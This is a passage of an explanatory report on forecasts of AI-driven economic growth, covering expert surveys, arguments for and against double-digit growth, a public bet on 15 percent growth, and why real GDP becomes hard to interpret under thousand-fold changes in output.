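| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | Range for 2045–2049 if rapid |
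|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

Respondents also named a growth rate that they thought actual growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and another that they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The last column gives the median of each.

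The figures for 2025 to 2029 are five-year averages, which hide some acceleration. If growth were 2.4 percent in the first two years, it would have to average 3.9 percent in the other three to reach the economists' 3.3 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that the US economy would be 25 percent larger by 2050 under the rapid scenario than under the economists' overall forecast.

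Very few economists expect anything like explosive growth. When the researchers combined the economists' full forecast ranges, they found a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent a year in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. That scenario has a 14 percent chance, so the chance of reaching such growth this way is about 1.4 percent. The total chance is somewhat higher because AI could also become as capable as in that scenario after 2030. AI experts were more open to fast growth, and some forecast rates well above 10 percent.

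Only 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey. The researchers had hoped to include well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but just two of the 69 economists who took part came from that group. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results. People willing to spend eight hours on the subject are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, which would tend to raise the forecasts.

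### Why robots do not raise the forecasts much

Low growth forecasts often leave out the automation of physical work, but the rapid scenario includes capable robots. The economists must have another reason to expect only 3.5 percent growth 15 to 20 years after such robots arrive. An economy growing at that rate doubles in 20 years, while Binder's automated economy doubles in 15 to 26 months, even when people consume part of the output.

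The economists' other answers suggest that they are not picturing full automation. In their median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress, 55 percent of adults still have a job or are looking for one, compared with 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Care and service workers make up 57 percent of the labour force, up from 46 percent, while skilled trades and industrial jobs shrink from 13 to 8 percent. Some economists also warned that GDP would suffer if many people stopped working, but losing those workers would matter little to GDP if machines could do their jobs.

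The scenario allows this reading because AI surpasses people at "most" tasks but not all, and automating the last tasks raises output the most.

In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Slow adoption and energy shortages are obstacles that could be measured. The lack of a precedent is a weaker objection, because no developed economy has ever had machines that could replace most of its workers.

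### What people disagree about

Cunningham had argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economic effects of very capable AI but disagree about whether it will arrive. The survey could be used to test this because it had separate questions about how likely rapid AI progress was and what effects it would have.

Suppose Ann gives rapid AI progress a 10 percent chance and expects 3 percent growth if it happens. Bob gives it a 30 percent chance and expects 10 percent growth. Both expect 2 percent otherwise, so their overall forecasts are 2.1 and 4.4 percent. Ann's forecast would rise only to 2.3 percent if she adopted Bob's probability of rapid progress, but to 2.8 percent if she adopted his growth estimate for that case, so most of their disagreement is about AI's economic effects.

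A variance decomposition splits the spread of a group's forecasts into the part that comes from each kind of disagreement. For long-run forecasts, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it will arrive. Similarly, assuming rapid progress raises the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s by one percentage point, but their range within that scenario is six points wide.

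Cunningham may still be right about the forecasts he collected, since Acemoglu's estimate and Korinek and Suh's assume very different AI. People in the survey disagreed even though they were all given the same description, but they may have read it differently. If one economist took "most tasks" to mean 70 percent and another took it to mean 99, they disagreed partly about AI's abilities, but the decomposition would count all of it as disagreement about economics.

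In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a self-described skeptic observes that technologists and economists still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their different starting beliefs may be the cause. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs much more evidence to expect a break from that trend than someone who starts from 10,000 years of acceleration.

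The gap between the overall and rapid forecasts also doesn't measure AI's effect on growth, because a world in which AI advances rapidly probably differs from ours in other ways that affect growth. For example, it may have avoided a war over Taiwan's chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts.

### How much a good record counts

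Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, and recent AI progress has surprised them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who assumed that whatever the company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress fairly well.

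This is a good reason to raise the 14 percent chance of rapid progress, but doing so changes the economists' growth forecast little. If rapid progress were certain, the median economist would still expect growth of 3.3 percent in this decade and 3.5 percent by 2050. For growth to reach 10 percent, economists would also have to be wrong about how that progress would affect the economy, which forecasts of AI's abilities don't test.

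Nobody has a track record of predicting accelerations on this scale, because none has happened since forecasters began recording their accuracy. The number of people who agree is also a poor guide. If dozens of economists all reason from electricity and computers, they are relying on the same two or three cases, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. Their explanations are more useful than their median forecast, because other people can check claims such as that firms are adopting AI slowly or that chips are running short.

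### Forecasts since the survey

Predictions published later in 2026 are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run Karger's survey, has since asked several groups what the world will look like by the end of 2030. In each group, about four in five people expected little change from today, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The questions did not cover GDP, so the answers are weak evidence about moderate acceleration, since a few years of 5 percent growth would not make the world look very different.

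The same article reports a much higher figure from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 in "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish. Reaching that level from a little over $30 trillion in 2026 would take growth of roughly 8 to 10 percent a year, part of which would be inflation if he meant current dollars. That rate is no higher than the bottom of Amodei's 10 to 15 percent range.

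The 32 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expect US growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports that Wall Street firms expect growth to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, partly because spending on AI may grow less quickly. Such forecasts are mostly about the cost of building data centres, which counts towards GDP immediately, and hardly at all about what AI will do once it is running.

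### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas give the clearest list of what would have to go right. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, so this skepticism comes partly from inside the industry. Both expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. But Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold together:

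- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to things that need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Lists like this can make an outcome look very unlikely. If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 33 percent. At 60 percent each, it would be 8 percent. But the assumptions are not independent, because AI that could automate the whole economy could almost certainly automate research too. It's also doubtful that growth needs all five.

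#### Fast automation

Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics expects AI to be about as important as the Industrial Revolution, but he rejects Silicon Valley's growth forecasts. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that however many cancer drugs AI can invent, each still has to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

These delays, like those from slow building permits, postpone growth more than they reduce it. But a ten-year delay matters a great deal for a forecast that covers only 10 to 15 years, so Garicano's point supports Moll and Imas on timing.

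The best reply to doubts about full automation is that very fast growth does not require it. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies a model by Davidson and finds that partial automation could produce decades of double-digit growth before the remaining human tasks slow growth again.

The earlier formula for the ceiling on output roughly indicates how much automation this would take. Growth of 10 percent a year for 15 years multiplies output by 4.2. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling reaches that level when AI can do 76 percent of all work, or 51 percent if everyone it replaces moves into the remaining tasks. Either share is far more than AI does today, but well short of all work. Firms would also have to adopt the technology within those 15 years, and the economists' doubts about adoption are strongest on this point.

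#### Demand for human service

The second assumption fails if the Baumol effect shifts spending towards things machines cannot make. Moll and Imas give messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and relational goods as examples. In Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes the relational sector as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. For example, people who want to watch a human dancer will not accept a robot, however well it dances.

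In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman disputes how much demand of this kind would last. His example is the claim that nobody would ever want a robot nanny. He argues that a mature robot would be better at nearly everything parents want from a nanny. It could give each child individual attention day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children, and provide medical care in an emergency. It would never lose its temper or get lazy when the parents left the room. It could also be as warm and funny as the best human nanny in the world, whom few families could hire today.

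Shulman also doubts that many parents would insist on a human nanny when a robot could provide better care for almost nothing. If incomes are fairly equal, hiring someone for an hour takes about an hour's earnings, so these parents would have to spend their days doing similar work for somebody else.

Erdil and Besiroglu similarly suspect that people who expect consumers to strongly dislike AI services are not imagining AI that performs those services very well. Patel also questions whether people serving other people could ever be a large part of the economy.

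Shulman's argument is persuasive for work that people value for its results, which probably includes most nursing, teaching and cooking. It is weaker where people specifically want a human, as in sport, religion or friendship. The cost argument also depends on fairly equal incomes. If a small group owned most of the machines, its members could easily afford to employ everyone else as servants.

Even a lasting preference for human services would take time to slow growth. Suppose people initially spend 20 percent of their income on services that only humans can provide, the supply of these services never grows, and the elasticity of substitution between them and machine-made output (σ) is 0.5. If machine-made output grows by 30 percent a year, it rises eightfold in about eight years. By then, human services take up two thirds of spending, and GDP growth has slowed to 10 percent a year. But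 GDP has more than tripled, growing by an average of 16 percent a year.

Scarce physical inputs would probably also start to limit growth late, since the doubling time of about a year in *The AI Industrial Explosion* already includes the cost of materials and energy. In the near term, messy jobs seem a better reason to doubt rapid growth than relational goods or raw materials. Many people are paid to deal with whatever goes wrong, and it is hard to tell from a list of tasks when a machine could do that.

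#### Buyers and investment

The writer Martin Ford has long argued that mass automation would destroy the market for the goods it produces, because the workers who lose their wages are also the customers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes his claim that an economy built on mass-market production "must ultimately go into decline" once automation has spread far enough.

The usual answer is that when wages disappear, the income from selling output goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it or invest it in more machines. In the Anthropic model's extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, yet GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI. The economy would produce fewer family cars and more data centres, but both count towards GDP.

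This answer works only if the owners spend or invest, and they could stop suddenly. The Business Times reports that JPMorgan's economists describe the American economy as flying on one engine, because high earners' spending and AI investment both depend on share prices. A crash in AI shares could reduce both at once. It would more likely interrupt rapid growth for a few years than rule it out, but a few years matter when the limit is 10 to 15 years.

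The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) criticizes economic studies of AI for rarely addressing what higher productivity will be for. Growth has to satisfy some need or want. AI that cured diseases or built houses would clearly satisfy many new ones, but AI that only made the same reports and advertisements cheaper to produce might not.

#### Cyber incidents

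AI that can write software can also attack it, and a serious attack on banks or power grids would destroy output. But a single disaster affects the level of GDP more than its long-run growth rate. In an economy growing at 15 percent a year, an attack that permanently removed a tenth of output would reduce average growth over a decade by only about 1.2 percentage points. To hold growth below 10 percent, attacks would have to cause new, lasting losses of more than 4 percent of output every year. AI would also help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

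Attacks could damage growth more through the reaction to them than directly. If governments or firms switched off AI systems because they no longer trusted them, automation would slow across the economy, and Moll and Imas's first assumption would no longer hold.

#### Automated research

AI companies may have less use for automated researchers than it seems. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that computing power for experiments, rather than a shortage of researchers, limits their research. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guesses that the programme would move about five times faster with ten times as much computing power. If that guess is right, a million extra virtual researchers sharing the same chips would add much less than their number suggests.

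The supply of chips is growing quickly, however. If Nvidia's total computing power keeps doubling every ten months, it will rise tenfold in less than three years. AI researchers could also find ways to learn more from each experiment.

In Binder's calculation, robots that can do all physical work are enough for double-digit growth, even without further technical progress, so this assumption is not strictly necessary. Automated research matters mostly for developing those robots.

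The replies weaken Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions are necessary. They give much less support to the assumption that double-digit growth by about 2040 depends on most, that automation will be fast enough. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry expect fast automation because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. That seems plausible, since programmers are among the people whose work AI has changed most. Economists may make the opposite mistake because they have spent their careers studying economies that grew by 2 percent a year.

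### A public bet on 15 percent growth

Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and four others publicly agreed in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier.

| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
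|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

Comparing GDP with an earlier peak prevents a rebound from a recession, like the one after the pandemic, from counting as explosive growth. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

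A later account, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), gives different details. Relying on the economist Arnold Kling, it puts Moll's stake at $80,000 against $20,000, the same four-to-one odds as in the earlier account. It names Dwarkesh Patel as a backer of fast growth and the economist Robin Hanson as an opponent.

At those odds, each side breaks even if fast growth has a 20 percent chance, which people sometimes call the implied probability. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower, but either estimate could be far from 20 percent. The figure also comes from a handful of people who chose to bet against each other, so it is not a market forecast.

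The value of money also depends on the outcome. If growth reaches 15 percent, Moll will probably be richer and will hardly miss $40,000. If AI causes a catastrophe, nobody will collect. Both possibilities make the fast-growth side of the bet less attractive at these odds, so its backers may put the chance of such growth well above 20 percent.

The bet's threshold could also make its result misleading. If GDP per person grew by 12 percent a year for seven years, it would more than double, but Moll would still win. In the Anthropic model's extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent by the start of 2030. With the population growing by half a percent a year, that is 14.8 percent per person, just below the threshold. The bet tests only whether one very fast year happens by 2033, so a loss for MacAskill would be little evidence about growth in the 2040s.

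The bet is useful mainly because both sides had to name a measure, a threshold and a date, which makes it more precise than most other claims about explosive growth.

### What interest rates suggest

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if bond investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone have even less reason to save. In 2023, the three economists concluded that rates were too low for investors to expect either outcome in the next few decades.

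The standard formula behind the argument is

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people prefer to have things sooner, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, 2 percent growth implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and 30 percent growth implies a rate of 31 percent.

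American mortgage rates are near 7 percent, and forecasters expect inflation of about 2.5 percent in 2027, so lenders earn around 4.5 percent after inflation, part of which covers their costs and the risk of default. Nobody who was sure of 30 percent growth would lend at that rate, especially if a robot could pay for itself within a year or two.

But interest rates might not rise much even if investors thought explosive growth was quite possible. The next table applies the same reasoning to a ten-year loan, assuming that consumption either rises tenfold over the ten years or grows by 2 percent a year.

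| Chance of a tenfold rise in ten years | Interest rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 27% |

Repayment is worth little to lenders if they are already ten times as rich, so the interest rate depends mostly on the ordinary outcome and rises slowly at first. A 10 percent chance of becoming that rich adds only one percentage point, and government borrowing or a surge in data-centre construction could easily add as much.

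Today's interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors as a group do not confidently expect explosive growth within the length of an ordinary loan. But the rates don't show whether investors see a 10 percent chance of it or no chance. The formula also depends on consumption, which could grow slowly for lenders even while GDP grew very fast, if the economy put most of its output into building more machines.

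## What a thousand-fold rise in GDP would measure

Forecasts, models and bets about AI mostly use real GDP, which works well when output grows by a few percent a year and next year's goods resemble this year's. Statisticians add up haircuts, houses and software by weighting each by its price. Any change large enough to multiply output by a thousand would also change most prices enormously, so the total would depend heavily on which year's prices they used.

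### Four ways to add up the same economy

There is no single inflation number, because the prices of different goods change by different amounts, as Moulton (2003) points out in *Working with Chain-type Aggregates*, a presentation from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

Suppose people in an economy spend $100 a year, half on digital goods and half on physical goods, and every unit costs $1. Digital output then rises 1,000-fold, from 50 units to 50,000, while the price per unit falls to a tenth of a cent. The quantity and price of physical goods don't change. People still spend $50 on each category, so GDP in current dollars stays the same.

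A Laspeyres index values the output of both years at the old prices (p₀ and q₀ are the old prices and quantities, p₁ and q₁ the new ones):

L = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀ = (50,000 + 50) / (50 + 50) = 500.5

A Paasche index values both at the new prices, which make the original 50 digital units worth only five cents:

P = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀ = (50 + 50) / (0.05 + 50) = 2.0

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, √(L × P), or 31.6. Statisticians can also chain an index, which means comparing each year only with the year before and multiplying the results.

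| Method | Rise in real GDP | Growth per year if it takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices (Laspeyres) | 500 times | 86% |
| New prices (Paasche) | 2 times | 7% |
| Fisher, first year against last | 32 times | 41% |
| Fisher, chained every year | 32 times | 41% |
| Laspeyres, chained every year | 57 times | 50% |

The same goods therefore count as explosive growth by four of the methods and as fairly ordinary catch-up growth by the other.

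The United States has chained Fisher indexes since 1996, and Statistics Canada has done so since 2001. The IMF's manual on quarterly accounts also allows countries to chain Laspeyres indexes. At today's growth rates the two formulas give similar results, but in the example they differ by almost a factor of two.

American statisticians stopped measuring growth at fixed prices because of computers. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated that US growth in 1998 was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Computers were so expensive in 1970 that valuing the computers of 1998 at 1970 prices makes growth in the late 1990s look enormous.

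Chaining solves this problem, but chained dollar amounts for different industries do not add up to the total. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP therefore does not correctly measure growth in the rest of the economy. Whelan shows that doing so gives a misleadingly low 2.1 percent a year for 1996 to 1998, when the whole economy grew by 3.8 percent. Anyone who calculates AI's share of real GDP this way will make the same mistake.

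For the same change in quantities, the result also depends on how far prices fall. In the example, the digital price falls by the same factor as output rises, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price would fall a million-fold relative to physical goods, and chained GDP would only double. With an elasticity of 2, the price would fall about 32-fold and GDP would rise 266-fold.

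Very different economies can also have the same GDP. If spending stays evenly split between digital output and everything else, chained real GDP rises a thousand-fold whether people have a thousand times as much of everything or a million times as much digital output and no more houses, meals or hospital beds.

### Why Trammell says real GDP is not a quantity

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that measuring real GDP growth has a more basic problem than the choice of formula, because total growth depends on the order in which output and spending shares change. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. If a good with 20 percent of spending grows by 10 percent, it adds 2 percentage points to growth. If it grows by 10 percent after its share has risen to 40 percent, it adds 4 percentage points.

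In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell says real GDP "is not a quantity" because measured growth between two dates depends on the order of events between them. He imagines two versions of American history that are identical in 1950 and again, atom for atom, in 2025. In one of them, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Even with perfect data, measured growth over the 75 years could differ between the two. In principle, some order of events would produce any given growth figure.

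The order does not matter if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same share of income on each good however rich they become. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Real people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so the condition fails.

New goods make the problem worse. In one of Trammell's examples, people at first have only food, and its quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows by 1 percent a year. Extra food benefits people less and less, so they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, yet real GDP ends up lower than it would have been. If the music then disappeared, GDP would fall further, although people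 would have the same amount of food as if music had never been invented.

A more extreme version has an endless series of goods, each of which eventually becomes free and unlimited. Trammell compares them to books. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Measured growth in this model never changes, because by the time a good becomes unlimited, nobody spends anything on it. New goods could also slow growth by spreading researchers over more products, so each improves more slowly.

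GDP growth can also overstate how much better off people become. Trammell gave Epoch AI the example of an economy that produces only horses, which people ride, milk and use for leather. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would give anyone the life of a middle-class American today. Real GDP would still rise without limit as the herd grew. Similarly, a thousand times as much of today's goods might be worth less to people than a moderate amount of goods that nobody has invented yet.

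Anson Ho, who interviewed him, replied that he would still call real GDP a quantity. Physicists call work a quantity, though it also depends on the path a system takes. On either view, someone who knows only that GDP in 2060 is a thousand times today's cannot infer what people have.

Trammell thinks GDP is a poor guide to which of several possible futures would be better, but he accepts that it is a good guide for many other comparisons. People in countries with higher GDP nearly always live better, and so do people in richer decades of the same country's history. He proves that it is mathematically possible for growth to take any value, but he does not estimate how large the effect would be for a likely path of technology. It is probably modest for a decade of growth at 5 or 10 percent, but nobody can say how large it would be for a thousand-fold rise.

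His own forecast is correspondingly vague. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human company, limits GDP before growth rises more than tenfold. If machines take over everything, his middle 50% range for the peak growth rate is ten to a trillion times today's rate. Overall, he gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. He also notes that a government ban on renting out beaches would remove some of these limits from the statistics, raising measured growth while making people worse off.

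### Shulman's $50 billion per person

Shulman gets his figure of more than $50 billion of skilled mental work per person a year by multiplying the work that 50,000 machine brains could do by a high-end American wage. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says the figure is "at today's prices", so it is a Laspeyres valuation, like the 500-fold rise in the example.

One can reasonably read the figure as a count of hours. Fifty thousand brain-equivalents working around the clock do 438 million hours of work a year, or about 75,000 hours for every hour one person is awake.

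Nobody could earn or spend $50 billion a year this way, though. The first few hours of expert advice a week might be worth $100 each to an ordinary family, but the 75,000th hour of thought about a single evening would be worth almost nothing. If competition drove the price of an hour's work down to the cost of the electricity it used, at 20 watts and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the same labour would sell for $876,000 per person instead of $44 billion. Cheaper electricity would lower that figure further.

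The figure is not an estimate of GDP either, because GDP counts final goods and most mental work is an input to them, as an architect's hours are an input to a house.

The measured rise in real GDP depends heavily on which prices are used. Suppose that half of today's spending pays for mental work and that each person on Earth now supplies 1,000 hours of it a year, both generous assumptions. The machines would then supply 438,000 times as much mental work as people do now. If physical output stayed the same and spending stayed evenly split between the two, real GDP would rise 219,000-fold at old prices, twofold at new prices and about 660-fold with yearly chaining.

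### The price of light

Light is an important good that has already become thousands of times more plentiful. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus wanted to know how much work people in different periods had to do for the same amount of light. He burned 9 kilograms of wood in a fireplace and measured the firelight with a light meter, then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. The fire lasted three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a better light.

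According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood once produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. In 1900, 60 hours of work bought ten days of light, and by the early 1990s it bought 52 years. The work needed for a given amount of light had fallen by a factor of about 500,000.

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that traditional price indexes understate the growth of lighting output since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. If statisticians track the price of candles and later the price of bulbs without comparing how much light each gives, the data leave out the gain from switching to bulbs, which was the largest improvement.

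*Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) reports that light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. People used 6,500 times as much of it per person, and GDP per person was 15 times as high.

Light barely affected that total, because people spend so little on it. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate by Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia, an American research laboratory, that the world has spent about 0.72 percent of its GDP on light for 300 years. At that share, a 6,500-fold increase adds only 6.5 percent to chained real GDP. At the prices of 1800, the same increase would have made Britons 48 times as rich with no other change. Equitable Growth puts the gain from better lighting since Babylonian times at 90 percent of income, but its own numbers give 9 percent.

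The share may have been less steady in Britain. By Fouquet and Pearson's figures, spending on light per person about doubled while income rose 15-fold, so light's share of income fell by roughly 85 percent. If so, light would have added even less to growth in the later years.

Saying that people had 6,500 times as much light poorly describes life in 2000. They could read in bed, work night shifts and walk home safely, but beyond some point more light was of no use. Abundant machine thinking might also make new activities possible and then stop adding much. But AI would affect a much larger share of spending than lighting does, so errors in measuring it would distort GDP figures more. If half of all spending went to services that became ten times better and statisticians missed the improvement, they would understate real GDP by a factor of about three.

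### What GDP would leave out

Statisticians already struggle to measure improvements in quality. *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity* (Feldstein, 2017) argues that official figures understate growth because they miss much of the value of better products and even more of the value of new ones.

Free services are an extreme case because a product with a price of zero has no weight in GDP. Hulten and Nakamura (2020) argue that GDP mostly omits the information people get free online, so slower GDP growth need not mean slower growth in well-being. If a free AI model gave everyone medical advice as good as a doctor's, GDP might fall because people would pay for fewer appointments.

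GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. It counts the cooking in a restaurant meal but only the ingredients of the same meal made at home. A family with a household robot might stop paying others for cooking, cleaning and childcare and get more of all three, but GDP would include only what the family paid for the robot and its electricity. Leisure is left out too. If AI let everyone produce the same output in half the hours, people would gain years of free time but real GDP would stay the same.

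Trammell thinks better surveys could in principle solve these measurement problems. Researchers on the GDP-B project, for example, ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. But his more basic objection is that the total depends on the order of events, and even perfect surveys would not change that.

Moll and Imas also expect GDP to miss some of AI's benefits. This matters for their bet because AI could greatly improve people's lives without pushing measured growth to 15 percent.

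### What GDP could overstate

GDP is a gross measure, which means it counts a new machine in full even if it only replaces one that wore out. According to the draft international rules in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024), this wear should be subtracted from value added because it is a cost of production. Statisticians mostly use the gross figure anyway, partly by tradition and partly because wear is hard to measure.

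The difference is moderate today but could be very large in an economy with the short-lived equipment that Binder considers best for fast growth, such as solar panels that last a year. If such an economy produced $100 of output and used $60 of it to replace worn-out machines, GDP would be $100, but people would have only $40 to consume or invest in expansion.

Expansion could take most of the rest. If people consume 75 percent of output today and only 5 percent after a thousand-fold rise in GDP, consumption rises 67-fold. At 1 percent, it rises 13-fold. Either would be an enormous increase in average consumption, but the average doesn't show how consumption is distributed. If a few owners of machines did most of the consuming, many people could be poorer than they are now.

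### Physical measures

Someone who wants to describe a fully automated economy can avoid some of these problems by counting physical things.

| Measure | How to check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Energy captured | power-plant records, satellite images of solar farms | how efficiently people use the energy |
| Computing capacity | chip production, data-centre electricity use | the quality of the software and the value of its results |
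| Number of robots | factory output and sales | what each robot can do and for how many hours |
| Tonnes of material | output of mines, steelworks and cement plants | design, and whether anyone needs the product |

These are easier to forecast because they depend mainly on engineering and physics. Estimating how much sunlight solar panels could capture does not require knowing what people will want to buy in 2060 or what those things will cost. They are also easier to check along the way. Anyone can see from published energy statistics whether the world is moving towards Shulman's million watts per person.

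Each measure can still mislead if people treat it as a measure of output. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports that lighting became almost 1,400 times more efficient between 1300 and 2000. A record of the energy used for lighting would not show that improvement. Measures of computing have the same problem, since better software can do more with the same chips.

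The number of robots depends on how "robot" is defined. Most of the roughly 50 million made in 2025 were vacuum cleaners and drones, so a tenfold increase in humanoids, which might matter a great deal for physical work, would have raised the total by only 0.3 percent. Weight is an even cruder measure, because a tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of computer chips.

A forecaster could combine these measures into one index, but would need to decide how many robots are worth a gigawatt of power. That requires prices or something like them, so the index would have the same problems as GDP. Listing several physical quantities separately is more informative.

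None of them measures how well people live. For that, Trammell suggests improving on a measure he developed with Charles Jones, which combines interest rates with how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. He would use energy consumption to track how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources, and he tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a guide to how fast the world seems to be changing. Another option is to count the hours people must work to buy a given good, as Nordhaus did with light. That works across thousands of years of history, but it would fail under full automation, when few people might work for pay.

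## What detailed scenarios can and cannot tell us

Figures for energy, computing power and robots would show roughly how large an automated economy was, but not how people spent their time, what they owned or who governed them. Writers usually describe these things in a scenario, a course of events that follows from stated assumptions. A scenario doesn't need a probability, though readers often assign one without noticing.

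### Why the details are hard to predict

Most of what a vastly larger economy would produce does not exist yet. If someone in 1800 had known that Britons would use 6,500 times as much light by 2000, they could not have worked out that people would watch television. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, hesitated to turn his technology predictions into GDP forecasts in *The Singularity Is Near*.

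Ownership depends on political decisions that nobody has made yet. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says he does not worry that people without wages would be poor, because governments already redistribute a noticeable share of output and some spend about half of GDP. If output per person rose a hundredfold and a government shared out 10 percent of it equally, everyone would receive ten times today's average income. But Shulman assumes that citizens keep some political influence or that rulers are willing to share. Otherwise, most people could have nothing in an economy with the same GDP.

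Ownership of natural resources is similarly hard to forecast. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have only a few, and no country owns the open ocean or the rest of the solar system. Governments could divide these unowned areas by population, or the leading power could occupy them. A forecast of who will own which resources in 2060 therefore depends partly on guesses about treaties that nobody has negotiated.

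Small differences in growth rates also compound into very different worlds. A thousand-fold rise takes about ten doublings, however long each one lasts.

| Output doubles every | A thousand-fold rise takes | Rise in output over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | 262,144 times |
| 2 years | 20 years | 2.8 times |
| 15 years | 150 years | 1.15 times |

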